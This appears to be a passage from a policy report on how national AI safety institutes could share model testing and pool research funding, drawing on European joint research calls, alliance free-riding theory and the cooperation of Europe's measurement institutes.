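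The value of a second test depends on whether the two institutes tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous ability that any one institute will miss 30% of the time. If the two institutes' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

Now suppose that they share methods. With probability 0.8, the second institute simply reproduces the first one's result, right or wrong. Otherwise it works independently. If *p* is the chance that one institute misses the ability and *c* is the chance of copying, then:

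chance that both miss = *p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

With these numbers, the chance that both institutes miss a dangerous ability is 0.3 × [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3] = 0.258, or 25.8%, which is only slightly better than the 30% with one test. Out of 1,000 dangerous abilities, the first institute would miss 300. An independent second institute would catch 210 of those, while one that shares the first institute's methods would catch 42.

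This also changes the best use of the money. If the first institute could use the second one's budget to cut its own miss rate from 30% to 25%, that would do slightly more good than a second test with shared methods. To match an independent second test, it would have to cut its miss rate to 9%. If several institutes each copied the first with probability 0.8, it would take eight of them to do as well as one independent institute.

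Real institutes won't fit the formula neatly, because they can make the same mistake without copying each other, for instance if the developer gives both of them a version of the model with the same fault. They could estimate *c* roughly by testing models with known abilities and counting how often they miss the same ones. The example also ignores false alarms. If two independent institutes each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models as dangerous, at least one of them would flag 19% of those models. More independent tests therefore mean more disagreements, and the institutes would need a way to settle them.

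Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes the same point without numbers, warning that institutes that share too much, or avoid duplication completely, may end up with a research "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same approach. In a young field, several institutes should examine some of the methods and results. Thurnherr adds that a strategy is harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others. Thurnherr offers this as a caution rather than a finding, and leaves it out of the paper's scheme for deciding what to share. But given the arithmetic, it seems to deserve more weight. If shared methods make institutes miss the same things, ten matching results could look like strong confirmation but provide little more evidence than one.

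### The burden on developers

The best argument against repeated testing is that developers have to take part in it. Thurnherr worries that AI companies could face a "complex web" of expectations from institutes in different countries, and would then devote effort to managing conflicting demands rather than to safety. If institutes agreed at least partly on methods, they would reduce that burden, but they would also be more likely to make the same errors.

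The burden on the company probably varies a lot with the kind of test, though Thurnherr doesn't quantify it. Tests after release hardly involve the company. For tests before release, it has to arrange access, answer technical questions and deal with the findings while preparing to launch. If ten institutes asked for this separately, it would be a serious nuisance, and the company could start refusing where access is voluntary.

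Much of that work, though, comes from arranging access, which is also the part the institutes learn least from repeating. They could agree on common security terms and a common way of reporting problems to the company while still writing their own tasks. The institutes would keep most of the independence that makes a second test worthwhile. The company would still have to host more than one test, but it would have fewer procedures to deal with.

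Thurnherr notes that coordination takes time and money, because institutes have to work out what to share and then share it. The ERA Expert Group similarly thought that some fields of European research might already have too much cooperation once its cost was counted. If a small test takes two people a week, and agreeing with nine other governments about who should run it takes a month, letting two institutes each run the test takes less time.

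## How do joint calls pool money across borders?

The funders in a joint call have to agree on who may apply, how to choose the winners, and who pays when a winning team has members in several countries. Payment causes most of the trouble, because few governments like funding researchers abroad. Some AI institutes have also tried a joint call. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a research fund whose partners include the Canadian and Australian institutes.

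### From topic to grant

A typical European call has five steps:

1. The funders agree on a topic and write the call text, including each country's rules on who may apply.
2. Each funder pledges a budget.
3. Teams with members in several countries, known as consortia, apply. Each funder checks whether the applicants from its own country qualify under national rules.
4. Independent experts score the proposals and put them in a single ranking.
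5. The funders work down the ranking and award grants until the money runs out.

National rules cause problems early on. ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) draws on a survey answered by nine of the first eleven networks to run calls under the EU's 2014 rules. Some call texts only linked to the national rules. Applicants didn't read those websites carefully and turned out to be ineligible, so ERA-LEARN advised funders to print the rules in full.

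National budgets are hard to get right because a country with many applicants and little money can run out early and block every project that includes one of its researchers. Funders try to predict demand from earlier calls, and some limit the full proposals they invite so that total requests are two to three and a half times each national budget. Running a call can also take considerable work. In one network, a panel of 32 experts assessed 570 outline proposals, and projects were due to start about a year and a half after the call opened.

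*Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (Gøtke, Amanatidou et al., 2016) examined 27 networks and found that the average call had a planned budget of about €21.6 million and 16 participating countries.

### Real, virtual and mixed pots

In a real common pot, the funders pay into one budget, which goes to the best proposals wherever the researchers live. According to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, the funders need a central unit to manage the money and must accept a joint body's decisions even when these send their contribution to people in other countries.

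In a virtual common pot, the experts still produce a single ranking, but each country pays only its own researchers. A project can go ahead only if every country with a partner in it has money left.

Hünermund and Licht (2016), in *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*, illustrate the difference with four countries, A, B, C and D. Each pays for two grants, and each partner in a project needs one grant. The table uses a slightly simplified set of six consortia that gives the same result as theirs. (Real calls usually require partners from at least two countries, so DD is there only to keep the arithmetic simple.)

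| Rank | Consortium | Real common pot | Virtual common pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BBA | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | BC | Funded | Not funded: B has run out |
| 3 | ACC | Funded | Funded |
| 4 | AD | Not funded: the pot is empty | Not funded: A has run out |
| 5 | DD | Not funded: the pot is empty | Funded |
| 6 | CD | Not funded: the pot is empty | Not funded: C and D have run out |

In the real pot, BBA, BC and ACC use up all eight grants. B and C each pay for two grants and receive three, while D pays for two and receives none. In the virtual pot, BBA uses both of B's grants, so BC can't go ahead, although the experts ranked it second and C still has money. ACC then uses the last of A's and C's money, so AD can't be funded, and D's two grants go to DD.

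Each country then gets back exactly what it paid. Both pots fund three projects and eight partners, but the winners' average rank worsens from 2 to 3 in the virtual pot. DD wins funding even though the experts ranked two unfunded projects higher.

Governments worry about ending up like D in the real pot. The demand that a country get back about as much as it paid in is called *juste retour*, French for "fair return". Whether this demand is reasonable depends on what the money is for. If D wants the best research on a shared problem and can use the results, it may not matter much who does the work. If D also wants to build its own researchers' skills, a call that never funds them has failed to meet that goal.

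Hünermund and Licht cite a 2012 estimate that 80% of European joint programmes used virtual pots. The obstacles to a shared budget they mention are *juste retour*, the temptation to free-ride on other countries' contributions, and the changes in national law it may require. Many European agencies struggled to put even small sums into a common fund, so a virtual pot was often the only kind they could join.

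A mixed mode combines the two. Suppose each of the four countries puts one of its grants into a shared pot and keeps the other for its own researchers. BBA, BC and AD can then go ahead. ACC can't, because it needs three grants and only two are available to it, one from A and one from the shared pot. One grant is left over, but the average rank of the winners is 2.3, much closer to the real pot's 2. D's researchers also get some funding.

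### What the virtual pot costs

Funding lower-ranked projects does little harm if they achieve nearly as much as the best ones. The most direct evidence comes from Eurostars, the Article 185 programme for small companies that do research. Its first phase had 33 participating countries and a budget of €472 million for 2008 to 2013. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU could add up to a third of what the countries paid, or a quarter of the total, up to a ceiling of €100 million.

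It's usually hard to tell what a grant achieves, because funders choose the best applicants. If the winners later grow faster than the losers, the grant may have helped, or they may just have been better companies. The virtual pot partly solves this problem because it sometimes skips a project and funds a lower-ranked one. In the example, BC misses out because B has run out of money, while ACC gets funded despite its lower ranking. Researchers can then compare funded and unfunded companies from projects of similar quality, knowing that the funding decision had little to do with the companies themselves.

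Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens, in *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (2026), describe how Eurostars chose which projects to fund. At least two technical experts assessed each project, giving it a combined score from 0 to 600. Projects scoring below 400 could not be funded, and those with the very highest scores always were. Between about 400 and 520, similar projects could have different outcomes, depending on whether any partner's country had run out of money.

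This comparison would mislead if clever applicants chose partners from countries with plenty of money. Hünermund and colleagues think that was unlikely, because applicants couldn't see how large each national budget was relative to demand. In a survey for the official evaluation, applicants said they chose partners mainly for their ability to help transfer technology or because they already knew them. The comparison also doesn't depend only on differences between countries, which matters because companies in richer countries might grow faster anyway. Two companies in the same country could have different funding outcomes because one had a partner in a country that ran out of money.

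Paul Hünermund and the economist Dirk Czarnitzki used these gaps to study the companies, then estimated what would have happened if a real pot had distributed the same money. Hünermund and Licht reported in 2016 that a job created through the virtual pot cost 27% more than one created through a real pot. But in the discussion paper behind this result, *Estimating the local average treatment effect of R&D subsidies* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2016), 27% is the amount by which a real pot would have reduced the cost. If the cost falls from €100 to €73, the virtual pot is about 37% more expensive than the real one.

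In the later journal version, *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, Czarnitzki and Hünermund (2019) found that a real pot would have created 53% more jobs and produced 48% higher sales. If the budget is the same, each job created through the virtual pot cost 53% more. This estimate should replace the outdated 27%.

None of these figures is precise. On average, the grants had no detectable effect on jobs or sales, and only the high-quality projects benefited. In slides from an early version of *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*, Czarnitzki and Hünermund put the average gain at 0.8 jobs per company a year, with a standard error almost as large. They calculated the cost per job by dividing the money by a small and uncertain number of jobs, so a modest change in method could change the answer a lot. The direction of the result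 is more reliable than its size because, as Hünermund and Licht point out, a virtual pot loses something whenever better projects achieve more, although the loss will differ between programmes.

The same slides include a mixed mode, in which half the money goes into a real pot. The estimated cost per job was €54,679 with the virtual pot, €41,847 with the real pot and €42,746 with the mixed one. Pooling half the money therefore achieved about 93% of the saving from pooling all of it. Hünermund and Licht reported that pooling only the EU's quarter would also have avoided much of the extra cost. That would have been easier politically, because no government would have given up control of its own contribution.

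The simulations keep the total budget fixed, which is their main limitation as a guide to policy. Governments might pay less into a pot that could send their money abroad. Even if a real pot creates 53% more jobs per euro, it would create fewer jobs overall if governments cut their contributions by more than about a third. Eurostars' budget rose to €1.14 billion in its second phase, so governments were evidently willing to keep paying into a virtual pot, but nobody knows whether they would have paid as much into a real one.

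### How EU money fills the gaps

In Eurostars, the EU's money topped up the national budgets. For the ERA-NETs, from 2014, the EU covered up to 33% of the cost of one large joint call per network and let the funders decide how to distribute its contribution. But the funders couldn't skip a project in the ranking, and projects below the first gap didn't count, at least when calculating the EU's contribution. In the example, the virtual pot has its first gap at BC, so the EU would help to pay only for BBA.

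ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* describes three ways to use the money:

- Share it among the funders in proportion to what each has contributed. Every country knows what it will get, but the list of winners may be short.
- Keep it all in a real common pot and use it to fill gaps. This usually pays for the most projects, but no country can count on a share.
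- Split it, with one part topping up national budgets and the other filling gaps.

Suppose the EU adds enough money for two more grants in the four-country example. If the funders use it to fill gaps, one grant can pay for B's partner in BC and the other for C's second partner in ACC. The three best projects then all go ahead, as they would in a real pot, and D still has its own two grants because none of its money went to researchers in other countries. Sharing the EU money equally would give each country half a grant, which wouldn't help any of them.

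In ERA-LEARN's 2015 survey, two-thirds of the networks set aside part of the EU money, usually between 30% and 50%, to fill gaps in national funding, and shared out the rest among the funders. The others planned to put all of it in a common pot, although some funders might then get none. Most of these arrangements were still plans, since no network had yet reported a final ranking to the Commission.

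The networks had other ways to avoid gaps. A government could increase its budget after seeing the applications, or one country's agency could pay for another country's researcher. Some networks scored proposals on a coarse scale, so that several would tie and the funders could choose the ones they could afford. Coarse scoring follows the rule about ranking, but it throws away some of the experts' information about quality.

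Gøtke and colleagues report that EU money in some cases doubled the number of projects a network could support. It made up about 30% of the planned budgets across the 27 networks. The members of the Network have no central budget like this, so if they ran a virtual pot, one of them or an outside donor would have to cover any funding gaps.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on the alignment of AI systems, which means making them reliably do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its original funders included the British and Canadian institutes, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities and public research bodies. Australia's institute, OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international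 coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks, and most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline, and the British institute's staff judged whether the project was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could do the work. Each shortlisted applicant then spent a few weeks improving the proposal with a member of staff. That person couldn't sit on the panel that assessed the full proposal, so that staff wouldn't champion projects they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions.

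The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. The winners came from only eight countries, which suggests that the funders weren't trying to spread the money evenly.

The funders kept a good deal of control over their own money. Each could score proposals by its own criteria, and funders other than the British institute could set different grant terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that some funders would accept companies as applicants, and that each grant agreement would be between the host organisation and the "funder(s)", not with a central fund.

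In July 2025, for example, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million to the project through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. That was about 3% of the initial total. A week later, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* specified that the money was for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* reported that it went to four projects at the universities of Toronto and Alberta (Brooks, 2026). Each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, and CIFAR counted all four as part of the Canadian institute's own research programme.

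Canada's share therefore worked like a virtual pot, with a guaranteed *juste retour*. The British institute's rules allowed it to fund researchers abroad, although it's unclear which funder paid for which project. The Alignment Project as a whole resembles a mixed mode, with one large funder willing to pay across borders and at least one smaller funder paying at home. But it is looser than the European version, because a member of this coalition could apply its own scores and turn down a project that the others liked, while every funder in a European virtual pot agrees to follow the same ranking.

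The looseness helps keep one country's empty budget from blocking a good project. A European consortium needs money from every partner's country, whereas the Alignment Project pays a single host organisation, which can pass money on to collaborators elsewhere. If Canada runs out of money, a British team with a Canadian partner can still get a grant from another funder.

In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer, but it has not followed. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. The arrangement depends heavily on the British institute that leads it. The Canadian and Australian institutes can still fund researchers at home, but they would need someone else to run an international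 competition.

### What a call for new evaluations would need

The Alignment Project mainly paid for ways to make AI systems safer, although its research priorities also included the design of benchmarks and evaluations, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Britain has also funded evaluations without pooling money. Its Challenge Fund offered researchers around the world grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work that could include new evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This is much simpler than a joint call if a government is willing to fund researchers abroad. Pooling makes more sense if the aim is to bring in money from other members or to produce tests that several institutes will use.

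The funders would first have to agree on a topic narrower than "AI safety", since their mandates differ. New tasks for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks would be a plausible choice, because the British, American and European bodies all cover that risk. The funders should also specify in the call what winners must deliver. A research paper about a test is of limited use to an institute that wants to run it. The institute needs the tasks, scoring rules and working software, along with some evidence that the test distinguishes weak models from strong ones.

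Each participating institute would need the right to use the test. The Alignment Project's terms are a good starting point. Researchers own what they produce, but the project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can extend that licence to others. A similar clause would let every participating institute run a new evaluation, whoever paid for it. Publication is harder because developers could train a model on published test tasks, which would make its scores meaningless. The Alignment Project left restrictions to be settled case by case, but the funders of an evaluation call should decide which parts will stay private before anyone applies.

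Speed matters more than it did for most European research. The Alignment Project announced its winners almost seven months after opening its call, and its projects last a year by default. A test developed on that schedule would arrive about a year and a half after the call opened, too late to help with the release of a particular model. A joint call is better suited to methods and task sets that institutes can keep using, though someone would have to pay to update them after the grant ends. The funders could also pay two teams to write separate tasks for the same ability, since independent tests are less likely to miss the same problems.

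A country would have less reason to insist on *juste retour* if its institute could use every test the call produced. Some governments would still want to support their own researchers, and smaller members might not be legally able to fund anyone else. A mixed mode would suit both. Each institute could reserve money for applicants at home, as Canada did, while a larger funder paid for the best remaining proposals from any country. Awarding each grant to a single host organisation would avoid most of the gaps.

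The larger funder should probably not be an AI company. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and a company's funding is easier to defend when it goes to research on making AI safer. If OpenAI helped pay for tests of its own models, people could reasonably ask whether it had influenced which tests were chosen, especially under rules that let each funder score the applications. The institutes could still accept computing credits from companies, as long as the companies had no say in choosing the winning applications.

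## Who free-rides, and what keeps contributions up?

A joint call needs governments to pay into it, but each has some reason to let the others pay. Once an institute has built a good test and shared it, the rest can use it at almost no cost. Free-riding means benefiting from such work while contributing less than one's share. A low contribution doesn't prove free-riding, because the country may be poor, short of staff or not interested in the subject.

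### Why shared work gets too little money

The standard explanation of free-riding comes from research on military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the larger members of NATO tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. They thought national interest was enough to explain it, without the moral superiority that some people credited to America. An army that deters a common enemy protects every ally, whoever pays for it. Each ally adds troops only while the extra protection is worth the cost to itself, ignoring what the others gain. The alliance therefore ends up with less defence than its members would be willing to pay for together. The ally that values defence most also pays the most, because once it has bought what it wants, the others have little reason to add more.

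The same reasoning applies to a test suite, meaning a set of tasks with the software and scoring rules needed to run them. Suppose ten institutes could use the same suite, and one values it at 15 while the other nine value it at 5 each. The suite is then worth 60 in total.

- If the suite costs 12, the first institute builds it alone. It gains 3, and the others each get something worth 5 for nothing.
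- If the suite costs 20, no institute builds it, although it is worth three times its cost to the group.
- If each institute pays a third of its own valuation, the first pays 5 and the others about 1.67 each. That covers the cost of 20, and everyone gains.

This agreement is fragile. If one small institute drops out, the first institute would rather cover the missing 1.67 than lose the suite. Even if five of the nine dropped out, it would gain by paying the difference. Each small institute can work this out and may decide to wait. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same weakness in alliances, where a large member can't credibly threaten to withdraw its contribution because it would lose so much.

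They tested the theory on 14 NATO members' defence spending in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share, but size left a lot unexplained. Portugal had one of the smallest economies and the second-highest share, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

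Olson and Zeckhauser explained cases like Portugal by arguing that a country that builds up its forces for its own purposes may strengthen the alliance too, so allies with private fears and quarrels can contribute more than allies who agree about everything. This is encouraging for the Network. The American institute tests Chinese models partly because the United States is competing with China, but any results it shares are useful to members with no interest in that competition.

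Olson and Zeckhauser called an ally "larger" if it valued the shared good more, which needn't mean it had the bigger economy. In the Network, that ally seems to be Britain, whose institute has about eight times the budget of the American one. But if spending is the only evidence of how much a country values the good, the theory can explain any pattern of contributions after the fact.

### How the type of work matters

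The alliance theory assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some shared goods depend on the best single effort and others on the weakest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. If everyone works on a single wall, safety may depend on the sum of their efforts. If each person builds one stretch of the wall, the enemy will come over the lowest stretch. If several walls stand one behind another, only the highest matters.

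An institute's products include all three types:

| Product | What its value depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Mostly the best effort | One institute builds it, or nobody does |
| Body of replications | The sum of efforts, if the institutes make independent errors | Each institute waits for others to do the repeating |
| Secure channel for secrets | The weakest effort | The least careful member exposes everyone's secrets |

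A test suite doesn't fit its row perfectly, because most institutes would want only the best testing software, but a second set of tasks may still be useful.

Hirshleifer showed that public goods tend to be more undersupplied when supply depends only on the best effort, and less so when it depends on the weakest. The security of a shared channel is an example of the second case. An institute that neglects it puts its own secrets at risk too, so it can't just rely on the others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer offered this difference as one reason people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and their experiments strongly confirmed the expected pattern.

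A secure channel is still not easy to provide. In Varian's model, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security, since the others gain nothing by spending more than it does. If members' costs vary, the weakest member of a larger group will be weaker on average, so a channel for ten institutes will tend to be less secure than one for three. Institutes also have difficulty knowing what security costs the others. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* found that when members know only their own costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient.

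### Who paid in Europe

By the end of 2015, the ten Joint Programming Initiatives had committed almost €265 million to cross-border projects, through 32 joint calls involving 37 countries. Seven countries supplied nearly two-thirds of the money: Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, France, Britain, Italy and Norway. These figures come from the summary of the 2016 evaluation by Hunter and colleagues. A later chapter gives more than €355 million for the same date without explaining the difference, so the total is uncertain.

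The seven countries that contributed two-thirds of the total include Europe's four largest economies and produced roughly 70% of the combined output of the EU and Norway. As a group, they paid about what their size would suggest. Individual contributions followed size much less closely. Sweden contributed the second most, after Germany and ahead of the far larger economies of France, Britain and Italy. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that big countries paid small countries' share.

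*Progress toward the ERA*, by Reale, Spinello and Zinilli, usefully distinguishes joining a programme ("formal" engagement) from paying for it ("real" engagement). It uses JoREP, a database of joint European research programmes, to study contributions to ERA-NETs. In 2014 these ranged from €20,000 to €7.2 million and averaged about €838,000. Between 2012 and 2014 the number of participating agencies rose from 82 to 130 and the links between them more than quadrupled, while the average contribution hardly changed. Some of the growth in agencies and links may come from better data, because the database concentrates on 2013 and 2014.

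Reale and colleagues found that a core group of countries, led by Germany and France, invested far more than peripheral ones. They attribute part of the gap to institutional distance, meaning that agencies find it harder to work together when their countries organise research differently. If that is right, telling peripheral countries to stop free-riding won't achieve much.

Rules for joint funding calls can also make a willing country look like a free-rider. In a virtual common pot, each funder pays only for its own researchers, so a funder whose researchers win nothing pays nothing, whatever it has pledged. In *Final Assessment of M-ERA.NET 2*, Rodriguez and Nerger (2022) compared pledges with spending in a network of 47 organisations that fund materials research. In the calls from 2017 to 2020, 15 funders spent less than half of what they had pledged, while nine exceeded their pledges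 by more than 30%. The Flemish agency pledged €4 million and spent about €0.1 million, while Saxony spent nearly five times its pledge.

The same assessment has a section on the "free-rider effect" that reports what rejected applicants did with their projects. A third of those who replied took their part of the project to a national or regional programme, and 16% went ahead outside any funding programme. These answers help to show whether projects need a grant from the network, not whether governments underpay.

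Rodriguez and Nerger also calculated how much research each funder got "for free". For every month of research that a funder paid for, other funders paid for an average of 2.13 months on the same projects. This figure mostly reflects how many funders share a project, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean free-riding. If three funders split the cost equally, each gets two months of other people's work for every month it pays for, even though none has paid less than its fair share.

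### Poverty and lack of interest

A country that contributes little is free-riding only if it benefits from the work, could pay more, and holds back because it expects others to pay. The European evidence rarely shows all three.

Lack of money explains much of why some countries contribute little. In the survey by Hunter and colleagues, every newer EU member state that replied said that limited financial capacity was a high or very high barrier to taking part, compared with just over half of the older members. This difference is what one would expect if the shortage were real, though officials may exaggerate it.

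Some countries also seem to have gained little from the initiatives. Half of the marginal players were dissatisfied, and most of them hoped to take part more, which suggests they weren't free-riding successfully. Karina Angelieva, a Bulgarian official, told the evaluators that her country had "a pure lack of knowledge of what joint programming is" and too few experts to take part properly. A country like this can't easily free-ride, because it needs people who understand the research to use other countries' results. Similarly, a test suite is of little use to a government without staff who can run it and interpret the scores.

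### Paying for central staff

The best European evidence of free-riding is the funding of the secretariats that kept the initiatives running. Most countries were unwilling or unable to help pay for them, even though the sums were relatively low. Marina Villegas, Spain's director general for research, said that money for operations was "more needed than the research funding money". Spain was one of the countries most active in the initiatives, but it too had difficulty providing cash for central costs.

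The theory of alliances would predict this. A government that joins a funding call usually sees its money go to its own researchers. If it pays for a secretariat, the benefit goes to every member, including those that paid nothing. Lack of money is a weaker explanation here because the bill was small. But many agencies faced legal obstacles to paying into a common fund, so some may have been willing to contribute but unable to.

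The European Commission filled much of the gap with grants to the initiatives. Hunter and colleagues thought the grants had been vital at the start but were not sustainable. Staff also had to spend time applying for the next grant, and governments had less reason to pay once the Commission had shown that it would. The Network has no equivalent of the Commission, but if Britain paid for all of its coordination, the other members could come to depend on Britain in the same way.

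### Remedies

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that lecturing small allies about fairness would be useless and divisive, because their low contributions served their national interests. They recommended changing the incentives instead, as NATO already did for common facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, which the allies paid for according to negotiated percentages. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the allies' combined income and accounted for 74% of their military spending, but its share of the cost of these facilities was only 37%.

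Percentage shares help because no member has to pay the full cost of an improvement. In the test-suite example, suppose the ten institutes could spend another 4 to add tasks worth 3 to the first institute and 1 to each of the others. The addition is worth 12 in total, but no institute would pay for it alone. If the first institute pays 25% of all costs and the others about 8.3% each, the addition costs the first institute 1 and the others 0.33 each, so all ten want it. The NATO figures probably exaggerate the formula's benefit, though, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, which gave those countries another reason to pay.

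Matched money works similarly, since a small institute can get two pounds' worth of work for each pound it contributes. Contributions may collapse when the matching stops, however. The EU added money to M-ERA.NET 2's first call, in 2016, but not to the next four. Funding for the selected projects fell sharply in 2017 but recovered to €32.5 million by 2020, slightly more than in 2016. Matching may therefore help start a collaboration that members later keep going. But the members were mostly paying for their own researchers, so this is weaker evidence that they would keep paying for a secretariat or a shared test suite.

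In-kind contributions suit members that have staff but little spare cash, or whose rules forbid payments abroad. Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden lent scientific staff to the initiative on cities. Norway hosted the secretariat of the oceans initiative in Brussels and gave it a substantial sum, and other countries sent people to work there. An AI institute could lend an engineer to maintain shared software. But a member may offer whatever it has to spare, and can recall its staff when it needs them at home. Hunter and colleagues considered the initiatives' mixture of cash, secondments and EU grants inefficient, though it did keep them running.

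Entry conditions make the most sense for a secure channel. Varian shows that a minimum standard of care can produce the right level of effort if members who fall short have to pay for the damage. The Network has no court to impose such payments, but it could require an institute to meet a security standard before it receives secrets. If a member can't afford to meet the standard, the others may be better off helping it than going without its information.

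A minimum payment for joining the whole Network would be harder to justify. Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined, and a rule based on spending could have kept it out without saving anyone much money. Europe offers little evidence on such rules. The officials who oversaw the Joint Programming Initiatives worked on minimum conditions for accepting or keeping an initiative, not for deciding which countries could belong to it.

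The Network could instead reserve some benefits for contributors, preferably ones already in short supply, such as a say in what the next test suite will test or engineers' time to adapt it to a country's language. Members would then have a selfish reason to contribute, and the results could still go to everyone. Withholding a finished suite would be wasteful, since another institute could use it at almost no extra cost, and withholding a warning about a dangerous model would be worse.

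### If the leader would do the work anyway

In the example where the suite costs 12, the first institute builds it alone. The other nine are free-riding, but they haven't prevented useful work or caused duplication. Making them pay would spread the cost more fairly without producing anything new, and if negotiating the payments took much staff time, the group could end up worse off.

The arrangement can still be inefficient, because the institute that wants a suite most may not be the one that can build it most cheaply. A small institute might be able to build the same suite for 8 but won't if the suite is worth only 5 to it. The leader also chooses what to test, and it has little reason to add tasks in Swahili, for instance, if only another member needs them. If one institute does all the testing, nobody independently checks for the dangers it has missed.

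Free-riding does most harm when the leader's priorities change. Suppose the suite still costs 12, but a new minister cares less about the risk and the first institute now values it at only 10. It stops work, even though the suite is worth 55 to the group, and the other nine institutes lose 45 between them. If each of the nine contributed just 0.25, the leader's bill would fall to 9.75 and it would continue. Small contributions that seem unnecessary while the leader is willing to cover the full cost could therefore keep the project going later.

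Research on neglected diseases gives some idea of how other funders respond when a leading funder changes its spending. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang studied funding from 2007 to 2013 for research on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases. According to a VoxEU account of their study, the United States supplied more than half of the government and foundation money, and other funders tended to spend less on a disease when the United States spent more. This is consistent with free-riding, but it could also be a sensible decision to put money where the United States wasn't spending it.

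These adjustments came almost entirely from funders that already worked on the disease. When the Americans cut back, government agencies rarely started funding work on a disease that was new to them. An AI institute would probably find it at least as hard to start from nothing, since it would need specialists, software and perhaps an agreement with a developer. If Britain or the United States stopped testing for a particular risk, members that had kept a few people working on it would be best placed to take over.

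## Why did Europe's measurement institutes cooperate more closely?

National metrology institutes, the public laboratories that keep each country's measurement standards, resemble the AI institutes more closely than Europe's grant agencies do. Each has its own budget and mandate, and each produces measurements that other people need to trust. Since 2007, Europe's institutes have spent part of their national budgets on research projects they choose together. They also belong to a worldwide arrangement from 1999 for accepting each other's results.

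### What a measurement institute does

Suppose a factory weighs ingredients for a medicine. A calibration laboratory checks the factory's scale against its own weights, and the national institute checks those weights against the national standard of mass. The national standard depends on the international definition of the kilogram. Every step adds some uncertainty, so the institute has to measure more accurately than anyone who relies on it, which is why the larger institutes do research as well as calibrate instruments.

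Europe's measurement institutes vary greatly in size. Germany's had more than 1,900 employees and Malta's had four, according to *The European Metrology Research Programmes* (Jarvis, 2015). Some countries also appoint specialist laboratories, known as designated institutes, to keep particular standards. NIST, the parent agency of the American AI institute, is also the American measurement institute.

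### Building a joint programme

By about 2000, European measurement institutes had more work than they could pay for. Industry wanted greater precision, and fields such as biotechnology, food safety and medicine needed measurements too, but public funding was flat. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on one of the early joint schemes, a study led by Britain's institute concluded that much closer coordination was the most realistic answer.

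Fourteen countries then set up an ERA-NET called iMERA in April 2005. Unusually, it included some of the ministries that paid for the institutes. These ministries had had little or no contact with their counterparts abroad, and iMERA let them learn how the others set priorities and budgets. In 2007 the institutes founded an association, EURAMET, to manage their joint work, and held a trial call. Three larger programmes followed.

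| Programme | Years of calls | Countries | EU money | National contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMERA-Plus (trial call) | 2007 | 19 | €21 million | About €44 million |
| European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP) | 2009–2013 | 22 | Up to €200 million | €200 million |
| European Metrology Programme for Innovation and Research (EMPIR) | 2014–2020 | 27 in 2015 | Up to €300 million | €300 million |
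| European Partnership on Metrology | 2021–2027 | 23 | €300 million | Almost €390 million |

A typical project solves a measurement problem that several countries share. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) describes one EMPIR project on the gauges that chip makers use to calibrate instruments for very high vacuums. Readings from these gauges could be wrong by 10% to 20%, and two gauges from the same manufacturer could disagree by that much. The partners developed a stable, portable gauge with an uncertainty of 1% to 3%, and a company now sells one based on the work.

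### Topics, leaders and money

Each yearly call has two stages. In the first, anyone can suggest a topic, and a committee of the institutes chooses which ideas to develop. In the second, teams submit proposals on those topics. Experts from outside the institutes discuss the proposals with the applicants in person and then rank the proposals, and the funders have to follow the ranking. *European Partnership on Metrology Annual Report 2024* (Merimaa, 2025) reports that the institutes published 50 topics in the 2024 call. The experts judged 41 of 47 research proposals good enough to fund, and there was money for 22.

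This lets outsiders choose the winning projects, but the institutes still control which topics the projects can cover. In the EMRP, the committee favoured topics the institutes already had the expertise and facilities to handle.

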